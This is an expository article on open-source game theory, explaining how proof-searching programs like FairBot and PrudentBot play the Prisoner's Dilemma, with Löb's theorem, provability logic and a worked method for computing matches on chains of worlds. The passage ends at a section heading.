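# Automated tools for working out how decision theories behave in games

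## Programs that read each other's code, and the logic of proof

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among actions given what an agent knows about its situation. Philosophers usually state these rules in prose and argue about what each one recommends in a given case. Some decision theories are precise enough to write as a computer program or a logical formula, so a machine can work out what they recommend. Much of this work concerns games whose players are programs that can read each other's code. Each player can then use logic to search for a proof of what the other will do.

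### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
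|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player gets one unit more by defecting than by cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (0 instead of −1). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone, even though both would do better under mutual cooperation.

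In a program game (also called an open-source game), each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the text of the other as its input and outputs C or D, and the table then gives the payoffs. By definition, every admissible program must halt with an action against every other admissible program. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect still form a program equilibrium, but mutual defection is no longer the only equilibrium outcome.

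*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term and proved that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a cooperative program equilibrium. Tennenholtz's program, which later writers call CliqueBot, compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defecting opponent and gets at most 0, so neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz also showed that in every finite game, programs of this kind can sustain any payoffs that some combination of strategies yields, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could hold that player down to.

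CliqueBot's weakness is that it tests its opponent's text and ignores its behaviour. One irrelevant comment in the code is enough to turn cooperation into defection, as Critch (2016) pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and so is a translation from Python to C++. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each proposed CliqueBot in the 1980s, according to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee gave his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other. A programmer can add a list of acceptable opponents, but then two programs can cooperate only if their programmers anticipated each other.

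Ideally, a program would respond to how its opponent behaves. The direct rule, "cooperate if and only if the opponent cooperates", does not define an action. Two programs with this rule satisfy it if both cooperate, and also if both defect. If one of them plays a program that does the opposite of its opponent, no assignment of actions satisfies both rules. Running the opponent's code also fails, because two programs that simulate each other never finish. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced "the opponent cooperates" with "there is a proof that the opponent cooperates". This change gives every match between such programs exactly one outcome.

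### Provability inside arithmetic

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard axiom system for the natural numbers, with axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication and a scheme of induction. It has no words for programs or proofs, so logicians use a fixed scheme to assign each formula, proof and program a number, called its Gödel number. Checking a proof, or running a program for a given number of steps, then becomes a calculation that PA can describe. PA can therefore express the claim that program X cooperates after reading the code of Y as a sentence about numbers, written [X(Y) = C]. Formulas can also refer to their own Gödel numbers, by the diagonal lemma, and programs can refer to theirs, by Kleene's recursion theorem. CliqueBot and the proof-searching programs below depend on this self-reference.

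The box (□) abbreviates one particular sentence of arithmetic: □φ says that some number codes a proof of φ in PA. This differs from PA ⊢ φ, which is a statement made from outside that PA does prove φ. Three laws connect the two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out:

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. It holds of the natural numbers for every φ, but it is not a fourth law, because PA cannot prove it in general. Löb's theorem determines exactly which instances PA can prove: if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

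For the proof, suppose PA ⊢ □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ such that PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), so ψ amounts to "if I am provable, then φ".

1. Laws 1 and 2, applied to the left-to-right half of that equivalence, give PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. Law 3 gives □ψ → □□ψ, so PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
3. The supposition turns this into PA ⊢ □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so PA ⊢ ψ, and by law 1 PA ⊢ □ψ.
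5. Lines 3 and 4 together give PA ⊢ φ.

When φ is a contradiction, ⊥, the sentence □φ → φ becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

This limit matters for programs that must prove that a search will fail. PA proves that a program that always defects will defect. It does not prove that PA contains no proof of the opposite, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything. The remedy is to add consistency as an axiom. PA+0 is PA, and each further system adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent. PA+1 therefore adds ¬□⊥ to PA, and PA+2 adds ¬□□⊥. A sentence φ is provable in PA+1 exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ, so the plain box can express provability in the stronger systems too.

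Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL) collects the laws of the box without the arithmetic. Its formulas contain propositional variables, the usual connectives and □. Its axioms are the propositional tautologies, the distribution law □(A → B) → (□A → □B) and Löb's axiom □(□A → A) → □A. Its two rules allow one to infer B from A and A → B, and to infer □A when A is a theorem. The law □A → □□A follows from these. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the variables with arithmetical sentences and reading the box as provability in PA. *A primer on provability logic* concludes that one can argue in whichever system is easier and transfer the result to the other.

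GL has two other properties that make it useful for games. First, an algorithm can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL, which no algorithm can do for PA. Second, if every occurrence of p in a formula A(p) is inside a box, the equation p ↔ A(p) has a solution that does not contain p, and GL proves that any two solutions are equivalent. This second property is why "cooperate if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates" determines a single action, while "cooperate if the opponent cooperates" does not. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that the solution exists.

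### Four programs

Four programs recur throughout the literature. In the formulas, ⊤ stands for a tautology, and each line gives the condition under which the program cooperates with an opponent X.

| Program | Cooperates with X | As a modal formula |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot (CB) | always | [CB(X) = C] ↔ ⊤ |
| DefectBot (DB) | never | [DB(X) = C] ↔ ⊥ |
| FairBot (FB) | if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot | [FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C] |
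| PrudentBot (PB) | if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot | [PB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DB) = D]) |

FairBot is also called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of opponent cooperation", as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains. If PA proves only true sentences, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while its opponent defects, because it cooperates only if there is a proof that the opponent will too. The same holds for PrudentBot.

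PrudentBot exists because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and so collects 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault rather than decent behaviour, because many things in the world fit the description of CooperateBot. Their example is a cold virus that "refrains" from mutating into something worse, which nobody feels obliged to repay by infecting friends. PrudentBot's second condition screens out such opponents. CooperateBot fails it by cooperating even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

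The second condition has to use PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA cannot prove that no such proof exists without the added assumption that PA is consistent. If both conditions used PA, PrudentBot would find no proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. For the same reason, it would not cooperate with copies of itself.

All four programs are modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's actions against it and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Its formula must be fully modalized, which means every variable is inside a box. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it distinguishes between programs that behave identically but have different text. Barasz and colleagues also showed that PrudentBot needs to check its opponent's action against DefectBot, because a modal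 agent that refers to no simpler agent and provably cooperates with FairBot must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

### FairBot against itself

Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, p ↔ □p. Before we do any logic, two outcomes are consistent with the code. If PA proves p, each program finds the proof and cooperates, so p is true. If PA does not prove p, both searches fail and both programs defect, so p is false.

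Most people pick the second. Critch wrote that he and the dozens of other mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question all answered wrongly at first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, about a version with a limit on proof length. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% predicted defection. These counts are informal, but people gave fairly similar reasons for their guesses. They thought a proof that FairBot cooperates would have to contain a proof that FairBot finds a proof that FairBot cooperates, and so on without end.

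Löb's theorem removes the regress. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if PA proves p. This fact is itself provable in PA, so PA ⊢ □p → p, and by Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ p. FairBot's search therefore finds a proof, and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev found this argument. It also answers, in the setting of a game, the question of what follows about a sentence that asserts its own provability, which the logician Leon Henkin posed in 1952 and Martin Löb solved in 1955.

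Two versions of FairBot written by different people can cooperate without having identical code. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. From the two programs' definitions, PA proves □A → B and □B → A, and therefore (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of each half, so PA also proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). Löb's theorem then gives A ∧ B. The versions can use different programming languages and even, within limits, different proof systems, a robustness that CliqueBot lacked.

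The outcome depends on which action requires a proof, and nothing in the argument favours cooperation itself. Critch and colleagues also studied the mirror image of FairBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and cooperates otherwise. With a large enough limit on proof length, this program defects against itself, although it looks more generous than FairBot. The Löbian reasoning is the same, with the actions exchanged.

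PrudentBot's match with itself reduces to FairBot's match with itself. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so PA+1 can rule out a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates, and therefore proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. The second condition is thus provably met, which leaves only the loop p ↔ □p, and PrudentBot cooperates with itself. It cooperates with FairBot by a similar argument.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

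Barasz and colleagues note that a Prisoner's Dilemma with exchange of source code resembles an older puzzle, which William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick first analysed in print in 1969. A player faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor that is almost never wrong has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The contents can no longer change, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Yet players who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1,000,000. In a program game, an opponent that reads a player's code plays the role of the predictor.

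Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected causal consequences. The choice cannot affect a box that is already full or empty, so the theory recommends taking both boxes.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains a million, so the theory recommends taking only that box.

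Updateless decision theory evaluates policies, which are rules that assign an action to each observation the agent might make. It evaluates them from the agent's standpoint before observing anything, then recommends the action that the best policy prescribes. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction varies with the policy, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box.

### What a machine needs

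A tool that works out how a decision theory behaves needs a formal agent, a formal game, and a procedure that takes both and returns the agent's action.

The short statements above need more detail before they define formal agents. Causal decision theory needs a causal model of which quantities the action affects, evidential decision theory needs a probability distribution that covers the agent's own actions, and a proof-based agent needs a proof system and an exact statement of what it tries to prove.

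A formal game must specify the payoffs, what each program reads, and how any predictor reaches its prediction. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a machine can compute with the rule "the closed box holds the million if and only if PA proves that the agent takes it alone", but not with a description of the predictor as "almost never wrong".

The procedure is the hardest of the three to provide, because running the agents may not work. FairBot, as defined here, has no limit on the proofs it searches, so against DefectBot it would search forever for a proof that does not exist. Modal agents can be handled without this search because GL is decidable. A program can determine whether a formula such as p ↔ □p makes p true by evaluating it on a chain of numbered worlds, without searching for proofs.

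## Computing a match between two modal agents

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program, klao/provability, that takes two modal agents and works out what each does against the other. Barasz and colleagues used it to check the results of their 2014 paper. The method treats a match as a small system of logical equations and fills in a table of their truth values, one row for each world, until the rows stop changing, which takes two rows when FairBot plays itself.

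A program like this can confirm that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, but not that PrudentBot is unexploitable, because that is a claim about every possible opponent. The paper gives ordinary written proofs for claims of that sort.

### Modal agents and rank

From here on, [X(Z)] is short for "X cooperates with Z". An agent X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank lower than k, and a fully modalized formula φ, such that for every agent Z, PA proves

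[X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], …, [Z(Yₙ)]).

CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot do not refer to any simpler agents, so they have rank 0. PrudentBot refers to DefectBot, so it has rank 1. The number of boxes does not affect rank, so an agent that cooperates exactly when □□□[Z(X)] holds still has rank 0. An agent can refer only to agents of lower rank, which prevents circular definitions.

The formula φ may also mention X's own action against Z, and the actions of Y₁, …, Yₙ against Z, provided every mention is inside a box. Barasz and colleagues proved that any agent written this way also satisfies the official definition, with a different formula.

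A match between X and Y begins with one equation for each player's action:

[X(Y)] ↔ φ_X([Y(X)], [Y(X₁)], …, [Y(Xₘ)])

[Y(X)] ↔ φ_Y([X(Y)], [X(Y₁)], …, [X(Yₙ)])

Terms such as [Y(X₁)] refer to matches against simpler agents, and each of those matches adds two more equations. Each move to a simpler agent lowers the sum of the two players' ranks, so the list of equations is finite. If X depends, directly or indirectly, on m simpler agents and Y on n, the list covers at most (m + 1)(n + 1) matches.

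### Why the equations have one solution

These equations have exactly one solution because of the fixed-point property of GL, which combines two theorems. For a formula φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ) in which every p is inside a box, the fixed-point theorem gives a formula ψ(q₁, …, qₙ), without p, such that

GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ, q₁, …, qₙ).

The uniqueness theorem concerns two variables p and p′ that satisfy the same equation. With ⊡A as an abbreviation for A ∧ □A, and leaving out the q's,

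GL ⊢ ⊡(p ↔ φ(p)) ∧ ⊡(p′ ↔ φ(p′)) → (p ↔ p′).

*A primer on provability logic* notes that both theorems extend to several equations at once. Uniqueness also carries over to arithmetic. If PA proves that two sentences each satisfy the equation, then PA proves that they are equivalent. Computing a match requires this arithmetical version because [X(Y)] is a sentence about two particular programs and need not have the form of a modal formula.

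Barasz and colleagues apply the theorems by recursion on rank. Substituting Y's formula into X's gives an equation whose only unknown is [X(Y)], because the recursion has already solved the simpler matches that appear in it. Solving the equation gives a formula with no variables, built only from ⊤, ⊥, the connectives and boxes, that PA proves equivalent to [X(Y)]. This formula depends on the agents' source code only through their modal formulas.

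*Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives a recipe for writing down the solution. The recipe labels the outermost boxed subformulas that contain p as □D₁(p), …, □Dₖ(p). For each i, it replaces □Dᵢ(p) with ⊤ and solves the smaller equation that remains, which gives a formula Hᵢ. It then substitutes Hᵢ for p inside the original □Dᵢ(p). For FairBot against itself, the equation is p ↔ □p. Replacing □p with ⊤ gives the solution ⊤, and substituting that for p in □p gives □⊤, which GL proves. The recipe works even when other variables remain in the formula. A naive implementation is slow, since k boxes lead to k smaller problems with k − 1 boxes each, and so to k! of the smallest ones. Computing a match takes less work, because the solution has no variables and we only need to find out whether it is true.

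### Filling in the worlds

In the chain of worlds, □D holds at a world if D holds at every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every boxed formula is true there, including □⊥.

1. Write down the equations for the match and for the simpler matches it depends on.
2. List every distinct boxed subformula in them.
3. At world 0, mark every box true.
4. Work out each action at the current world from the values of the boxes, using ordinary propositional logic.
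5. Move up one world. A box □D stays true if it was true at the previous world and D was true there too. Otherwise it becomes false.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until every box has the same value as at the world before. The actions at that world are the answer.

Step 4 works because the formulas are fully modalized, so once the boxes have values, the right-hand sides contain no unknowns. The procedure never requires a choice, which also shows that the match has only one solution. The rule "cooperate if and only if the opponent cooperates" fails at this step because it has no box to evaluate first.

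For FairBot against itself, p ↔ □p gives this table.

| World | □p | FairBot cooperates (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | true | true |

No boxed formula changes truth value between worlds 0 and 1, so the computation stops and FairBot cooperates. The longer proof using Löb's theorem gave the same answer.

Against DefectBot, whose cooperation is equivalent to ⊥, FairBot's equation is p ↔ □⊥.

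| World | □⊥ | FairBot cooperates (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | false | false |
| 2 | false | false |

At world 0, every box is true, whatever is inside it, so FairBot cooperates as if it had found a proof. From world 1 on, it defects, so the value at world 0 is a wrong prediction of how it plays.

The match between PrudentBot and FairBot needs a third equation to describe FairBot's match with DefectBot. Let p be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot", f "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot", and r "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot". Then p ↔ □f ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r), f ↔ □p, and r ↔ □⊥.

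| World | □⊥ (also r) | □f | □(¬□⊥ → ¬r) | PrudentBot (p) | FairBot (f, also □p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true | true |

FairBot wrongly cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, but this doesn't change the result. PrudentBot's condition depends on how FairBot treats DefectBot only in worlds where ¬□⊥ holds, which excludes world 0. FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate.

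Against CooperateBot, the requirement that the opponent cooperate becomes □⊤, which is always true. CooperateBot does not defect against DefectBot, so the other requirement becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which simplifies to □□⊥.

| World | □⊥ | □□⊥ | PrudentBot cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | false |
| 3 | false | false | false |

PrudentBot defects, and the table shows why the stopping rule has to check the boxed formulas. PrudentBot's action is the same at worlds 0 and 1, so a program that stopped as soon as an action repeated would report cooperation. But □⊥ is true at world 0 and false at world 1, which makes □□⊥ false at world 2.

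If PrudentBot tested both of its conditions in PA, it would defect against itself. It would cooperate with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ holds, so cooperating with itself would require □¬□⊥, which is true at world 0 and false from world 1 on.

A rule that does the opposite of its opponent has no consistent outcome against a rule that copies its opponent. The match does have a consistent outcome if each rule responds to whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates, written with □, instead of to the opponent's action itself. Arbital's *Modal combat* considers an agent, called ContraryBot here, that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Against FairBot, the equations are c ↔ ¬□f for ContraryBot and f ↔ □c for FairBot.

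| World | □f | □c | ContraryBot (c) | FairBot (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false | true |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |

ContraryBot cooperates and FairBot exploits it. ContraryBot cooperates exactly when ¬□□⊥ is true, and the formula is true because it means that PA+1 is consistent. Arbital derives an equivalent formula but mistakenly calls it false.

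### Why the last row is the true action

The low-numbered worlds describe how the agents would act if PA, or one of the systems just above it, were inconsistent. The formula □ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front, is true at worlds 0 to n − 1 and false from world n on. The system PA+n has the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, so only worlds n and above satisfy all its axioms.

Now suppose that X cooperates with Y at every world from N on.

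1. The formula ¬□ᴺ⊥ → [X(Y)] is true at every world. Below world N the left side is false, and from world N on the right side is true.
2. GL proves any variable-free formula that is true at every world of the chain, and [X(Y)] is equivalent to a variable-free formula.
3. PA therefore proves ¬□ᴺ⊥ → [X(Y)], which means that PA+N proves that X cooperates with Y.
4. The axioms of PA+N are true of the natural numbers, so what it proves is true, and X does cooperate.

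The argument for defection is the same, with ¬[X(Y)] in place of [X(Y)].

Step 2 can use a single chain of worlds, although GL in general also needs models that branch. Refuting a formula with free variables may require a variable to be true on one branch and false on another. According to a lemma stated on Arbital, in any finite model where the equation for p holds at every world, the truth of p at a world depends only on the world's height, meaning the length of the longest descent from it. A single chain contains every height, so no branches are needed.

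Conversely, if PA+N settles the match, then the value is constant from world N on. So the row where a player's action reaches its final value gives the weakest system in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2, … that can prove what the player does. PA proves that FairBot cooperates with itself, PA+1 is the first to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+2 is the first to prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. The last result agrees with the proof Barasz and colleagues wrote by hand. LaVictoire and colleagues remark that for every pair of agents in their paper, some PA+n decides the match. The table shows that this holds for every pair of modal agents, since every run settles.

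### How long a run takes

Each box changes at most once, from true to false. If □D is false at world n, then D fails at some lower world. That world is also lower than n + 1, so □D is false at world n + 1 too.

The values of the boxes at one world also determine their values at the next, so if none changes from one world to the next, none will ever change again. With b distinct boxed subformulas, at least one true box therefore becomes false at every step until the values settle, which happens by world b. Computing one more row confirms that they have settled.

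Each row takes time proportional to s, the total length of the equations. The whole run takes about b × s steps, and b is at most s, so the running time grows no faster than s². There are at most 2(m + 1)(n + 1) equations, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the definitions of the two agents and the agents they depend on. Keeping the equations separate saves time because substituting them into one another to get a single formula can make that formula far longer than the original system.

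Arbital gives a similar bound for a single equation with n boxes, under which the solution either holds at "less than n" worlds or fails at "less than n" worlds. The limit should be "at most n", because Arbital's own worked example, p ↔ ¬□p, has one box and its solution fails at one world.

These costs are low for GL because the equations of a match fix every variable at every world, so a match belongs with the variable-free formulas. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, summarizes the known results that deciding whether GL proves a formula takes polynomial time if the formula has no variables, but is PSPACE-complete as soon as one variable is free. PSPACE-complete means as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *A primer on provability logic* raises this complexity as a worry about modal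 agents, but reports that the program was fast enough to verify the paper's examples.

Nested boxes make runs long because each layer can add a world. A comment on the post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates, or □□[Z(X)] in symbols. It has rank 0, is unexploitable, and cooperates with itself. PrudentBot and this agent defect against each other, whereas PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate, even though the agent looks like FairBot with a redundant box. Against DefectBot, the new agent's action is equivalent to □□⊥, which is still true at world 1, so PA+1 cannot prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot turns to defection at world 2. The new agent turns to defection at world 4, because the change has to pass through both of its boxes.

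There is no limit to how far this can go. Barasz and colleagues define a family of agents, WaitFairBot_K, one for each number K. WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates:

[WaitFairBot_K(X)] ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(WaitFairBot_K)]).

Against CooperateBot, the condition on the opponent always holds, so WaitFairBot_K's move depends only on ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥. It defects at worlds 0 to K and cooperates from world K + 1 on. With K = 1,000, the table has about a thousand rows before the answer appears. A computer can fill them in quickly. The run is short relative to the formula, which itself contains about a thousand boxes, but not relative to a program that wrote K as a numeral. The WaitFairBot family is also an obstacle to defining a best agent.

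### What agents of rank 0 cannot tell apart

PrudentBot has to consult DefectBot because of a theorem about agents of rank 0. Barasz and colleagues showed that if PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that the agent cooperates with CooperateBot.

The proof is short. An agent of rank 0 has a formula φ with one input, the opponent's action against it.

1. Against CooperateBot, that input is ⊤, so [X(CB)] ↔ φ(⊤).
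2. Against FairBot, the input is FairBot's action, so [X(FB)] ↔ φ(□[X(FB)]).
3. By assumption PA proves [X(FB)], so it also proves □[X(FB)]. The input in line 2 is therefore equivalent to ⊤.
4. The two right-hand sides are then equivalent, so PA proves [X(CB)].

In the table for the match, FairBot's column is true in every row, like CooperateBot's. An agent that looks only at this column cannot distinguish an opponent that would retaliate from one that would not. It also has to check how the opponent treats a third agent. The assumption that PA proves X's cooperation is a weak one, since FairBot cooperates only if PA has such a proof.

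*Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether FairBot is the only agent of rank 0 that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. The commenter who described the double-box agent, working with the language model Claude, answered that it is if no box is inside another. In that case, every unexploitable agent of rank 0 is equivalent to ⊥, □⊥, □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ or □Q, where Q stands for the opponent's cooperation, and only □Q, which is FairBot, cooperates with itself. If boxes may be nested, the double-box agent is a counterexample, and so is □ᵏQ for every larger k.

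### More actions and more players

The same evaluation works for finite games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. The post *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* defines modal agents for any finite game. Such an agent has one fully modalized formula for each available action, and GL must prove that exactly one of these formulas holds. The agent also has to be given its player position, since the players may have different actions. Each row of the table contains one action per player, and the rows settle as before.

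In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In the ordinary game, each player should choose at random with equal probabilities. But because the rows settle, the game has no Nash equilibrium when the players submit modal agents instead, even if they may pick their agents at random.

The proof uses a player called PerseveranceBot, which at each world takes the action that beats its opponent's action at the previous world. A modal agent can change its action only when one of its boxes changes, and each box changes at most once, so any modal opponent eventually stops changing. From then on PerseveranceBot wins. PerseveranceBot is not a modal agent, because it never stops adjusting. But for any finite set of opponents there is a world N by which all of them have settled, and a copy of PerseveranceBot that stops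 adjusting at world N is a modal agent that beats them all. There are only countably many modal agents, so any random choice among them puts almost all its probability on some finite set. Whatever one player does, the other can therefore win with a probability as close to 1 as desired. An equilibrium would have to give both players that probability, which is impossible because they can't both win.

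The problem is that players may choose agents at random, but the agents themselves must be deterministic. The same post fixes this by letting agents choose among finitely many mixed strategies. The probabilities in these strategies must be algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with integer coefficients), and the conditions the agents test must be polynomial inequalities in the other players' probabilities. PA can decide all such inequalities, so the table still works. With these agents, every finite game with algebraic payoffs has an equilibrium, because each player can submit an agent that plays that player's strategy from an ordinary Nash equilibrium and ignores the others' code.

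The low worlds, which never describe actual play, can also be used to pass information between players. Suppose that player 1 picks at random among several agents that act differently at the first few worlds. The pattern of actions there can encode a joint plan, and the other players can use formulas that depend on what player 1's agent does at those worlds. The post uses this to show that players who randomize separately can still produce any joint probability distribution over their actions.

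Three-player games raise a difficulty unrelated to logic. Barasz and colleagues left open how three agents with access to one another's source code would divide a prize if any two of them could decide the division. In the post's version, three pirates divide ten gold coins. Whatever programs the pirates submit, some pair could do better by switching together to programs that cut out the third.

### Payor's lemma on the same worlds

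James Payor found another way to establish cooperation. *Payor's Lemma* states that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. Its proof needs fewer assumptions than that of Löb's theorem.

1. x → (□x → x) is a tautology.
2. Putting both sides in boxes gives □x → □(□x → x).
3. Combined with the assumption, this gives □x → x.
4. Line 3 is a theorem, so □(□x → x) is one too.
5. The assumption then gives x.

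No line uses the diagonal lemma or the law □A → □□A. The lemma suggests a different FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that if its own cooperation is provable, its opponent cooperates. In symbols, this is P ↔ □(□P → Q), where P means that the agent cooperates and Q that its opponent does.

A 2026 post, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, examines this agent on the worlds of provability logic, working downward from an assumption instead of upward from world 0. Suppose two such agents play each other and P is false at some world. Then there is a lower world u where □P is true and Q is false. The opponent has the same kind of formula, so Q can be false at u only if there is a world v below u where □Q is true and P is false. But □P holds at u, so P must be true at v, which is a contradiction.

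The same approach makes no quick progress on the original condition, P ↔ □Q and Q ↔ □P. If P is false at some world, then Q is false at a lower one, P is false at one lower still, and so on. No step in this descent is contradictory in itself. The assumption that P is false fails only because the chain has a bottom world, where every box is true and so P and Q are too. The post's author had needed an extra self-referential sentence and four worlds to complete this proof. The author regards two worlds as the more natural depth, because it corresponds to imagining an opponent who imagines oneself.

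*Is there only one FairBot?* points out that the two conditions define the same agent. To check this on the chain, first suppose that □Q holds at a world. Then Q is true at all lower worlds, so □P → Q is true at all of them, and P holds. Conversely, suppose that P holds at a world. P is equivalent to a boxed formula, so it also holds at every lower world, and therefore so does □P. Since □P → Q is true at those worlds, Q is true there as well, which gives □Q. An evaluator will thus return the same action for both versions of FairBot in every match. Payor's lemma only shortens the proof of cooperation.

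In the comments on the earlier post, its author tried to build a PrudentBot in the same style, without DefectBot. It would cooperate if both □(□P → Q) and □(□¬P → ¬Q) held, so that the opponent would cooperate if the agent provably cooperated and defect if it provably defected. The author later found a problem that seemed fatal, which two rows of the table show. Against FairBot, both players cooperate at world 0. Every box is true at that world, including □¬P, so □¬P → ¬Q fails because FairBot cooperates. From world 1 on, the proposed agent therefore defects against FairBot. Adding the assumption ¬□⊥ inside the box fixes that match, but the revised agent also cooperates with CooperateBot, which a PrudentBot is meant to avoid.

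### What the method cannot take as input

The evaluator accepts only modal formulas, which excludes CliqueBot and any other program whose action depends on the exact text of its opponent's code. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent must act the same way against two opponents whenever PA proves that those two act the same way against every opponent.

GL also has no quantifiers. A modal agent can test its opponent against DefectBot, or any fixed list of simpler agents, but not against all agents at once. Barasz and colleagues list an open problem about an agent that cooperates if some formal system proves both that its opponent is unexploitable and that the opponent will cooperate. Being unexploitable is a claim about every possible opponent, so this agent has no table.

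Uncertainty about the opponent does not fit either. The agents with mixed strategies described above can randomize, but they still learn about their opponents only through proofs. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* replaces the box with the condition that an agent's probability for a statement is above a fixed threshold. An agent can then believe A and A → B without believing B, because the probabilities of the first two can be above the threshold while that of B is below it. The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on inferring belief in B from belief in the other two. Payor's lemma still holds, because its proof requires only that an agent who believes a statement also believes whatever provably follows from it. The result is a theorem about cooperation under uncertainty, but it comes with no evaluator. In a later comment on Arbital, the commenter says they now think about decision theory mostly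 in terms of logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them over time, because provability logic is more restrictive.

Finally, a box means that a proof exists, however long. The agents in the tables are idealized and can, in effect, consult an oracle to learn whether a proof exists. A program that has to finish its search and act can check proofs only up to some length. LaVictoire and colleagues note that versions of Löb's theorem hold for proofs of limited length, and that the cooperation results carry over if the limits are large enough. The table doesn't show how large the limits must be. If two FairBots search only proofs of up to 100 symbols, they may both find nothing and defect, but the equation p ↔ □p doesn't include the length limit.

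## Computing what a proof-based decision theory chooses

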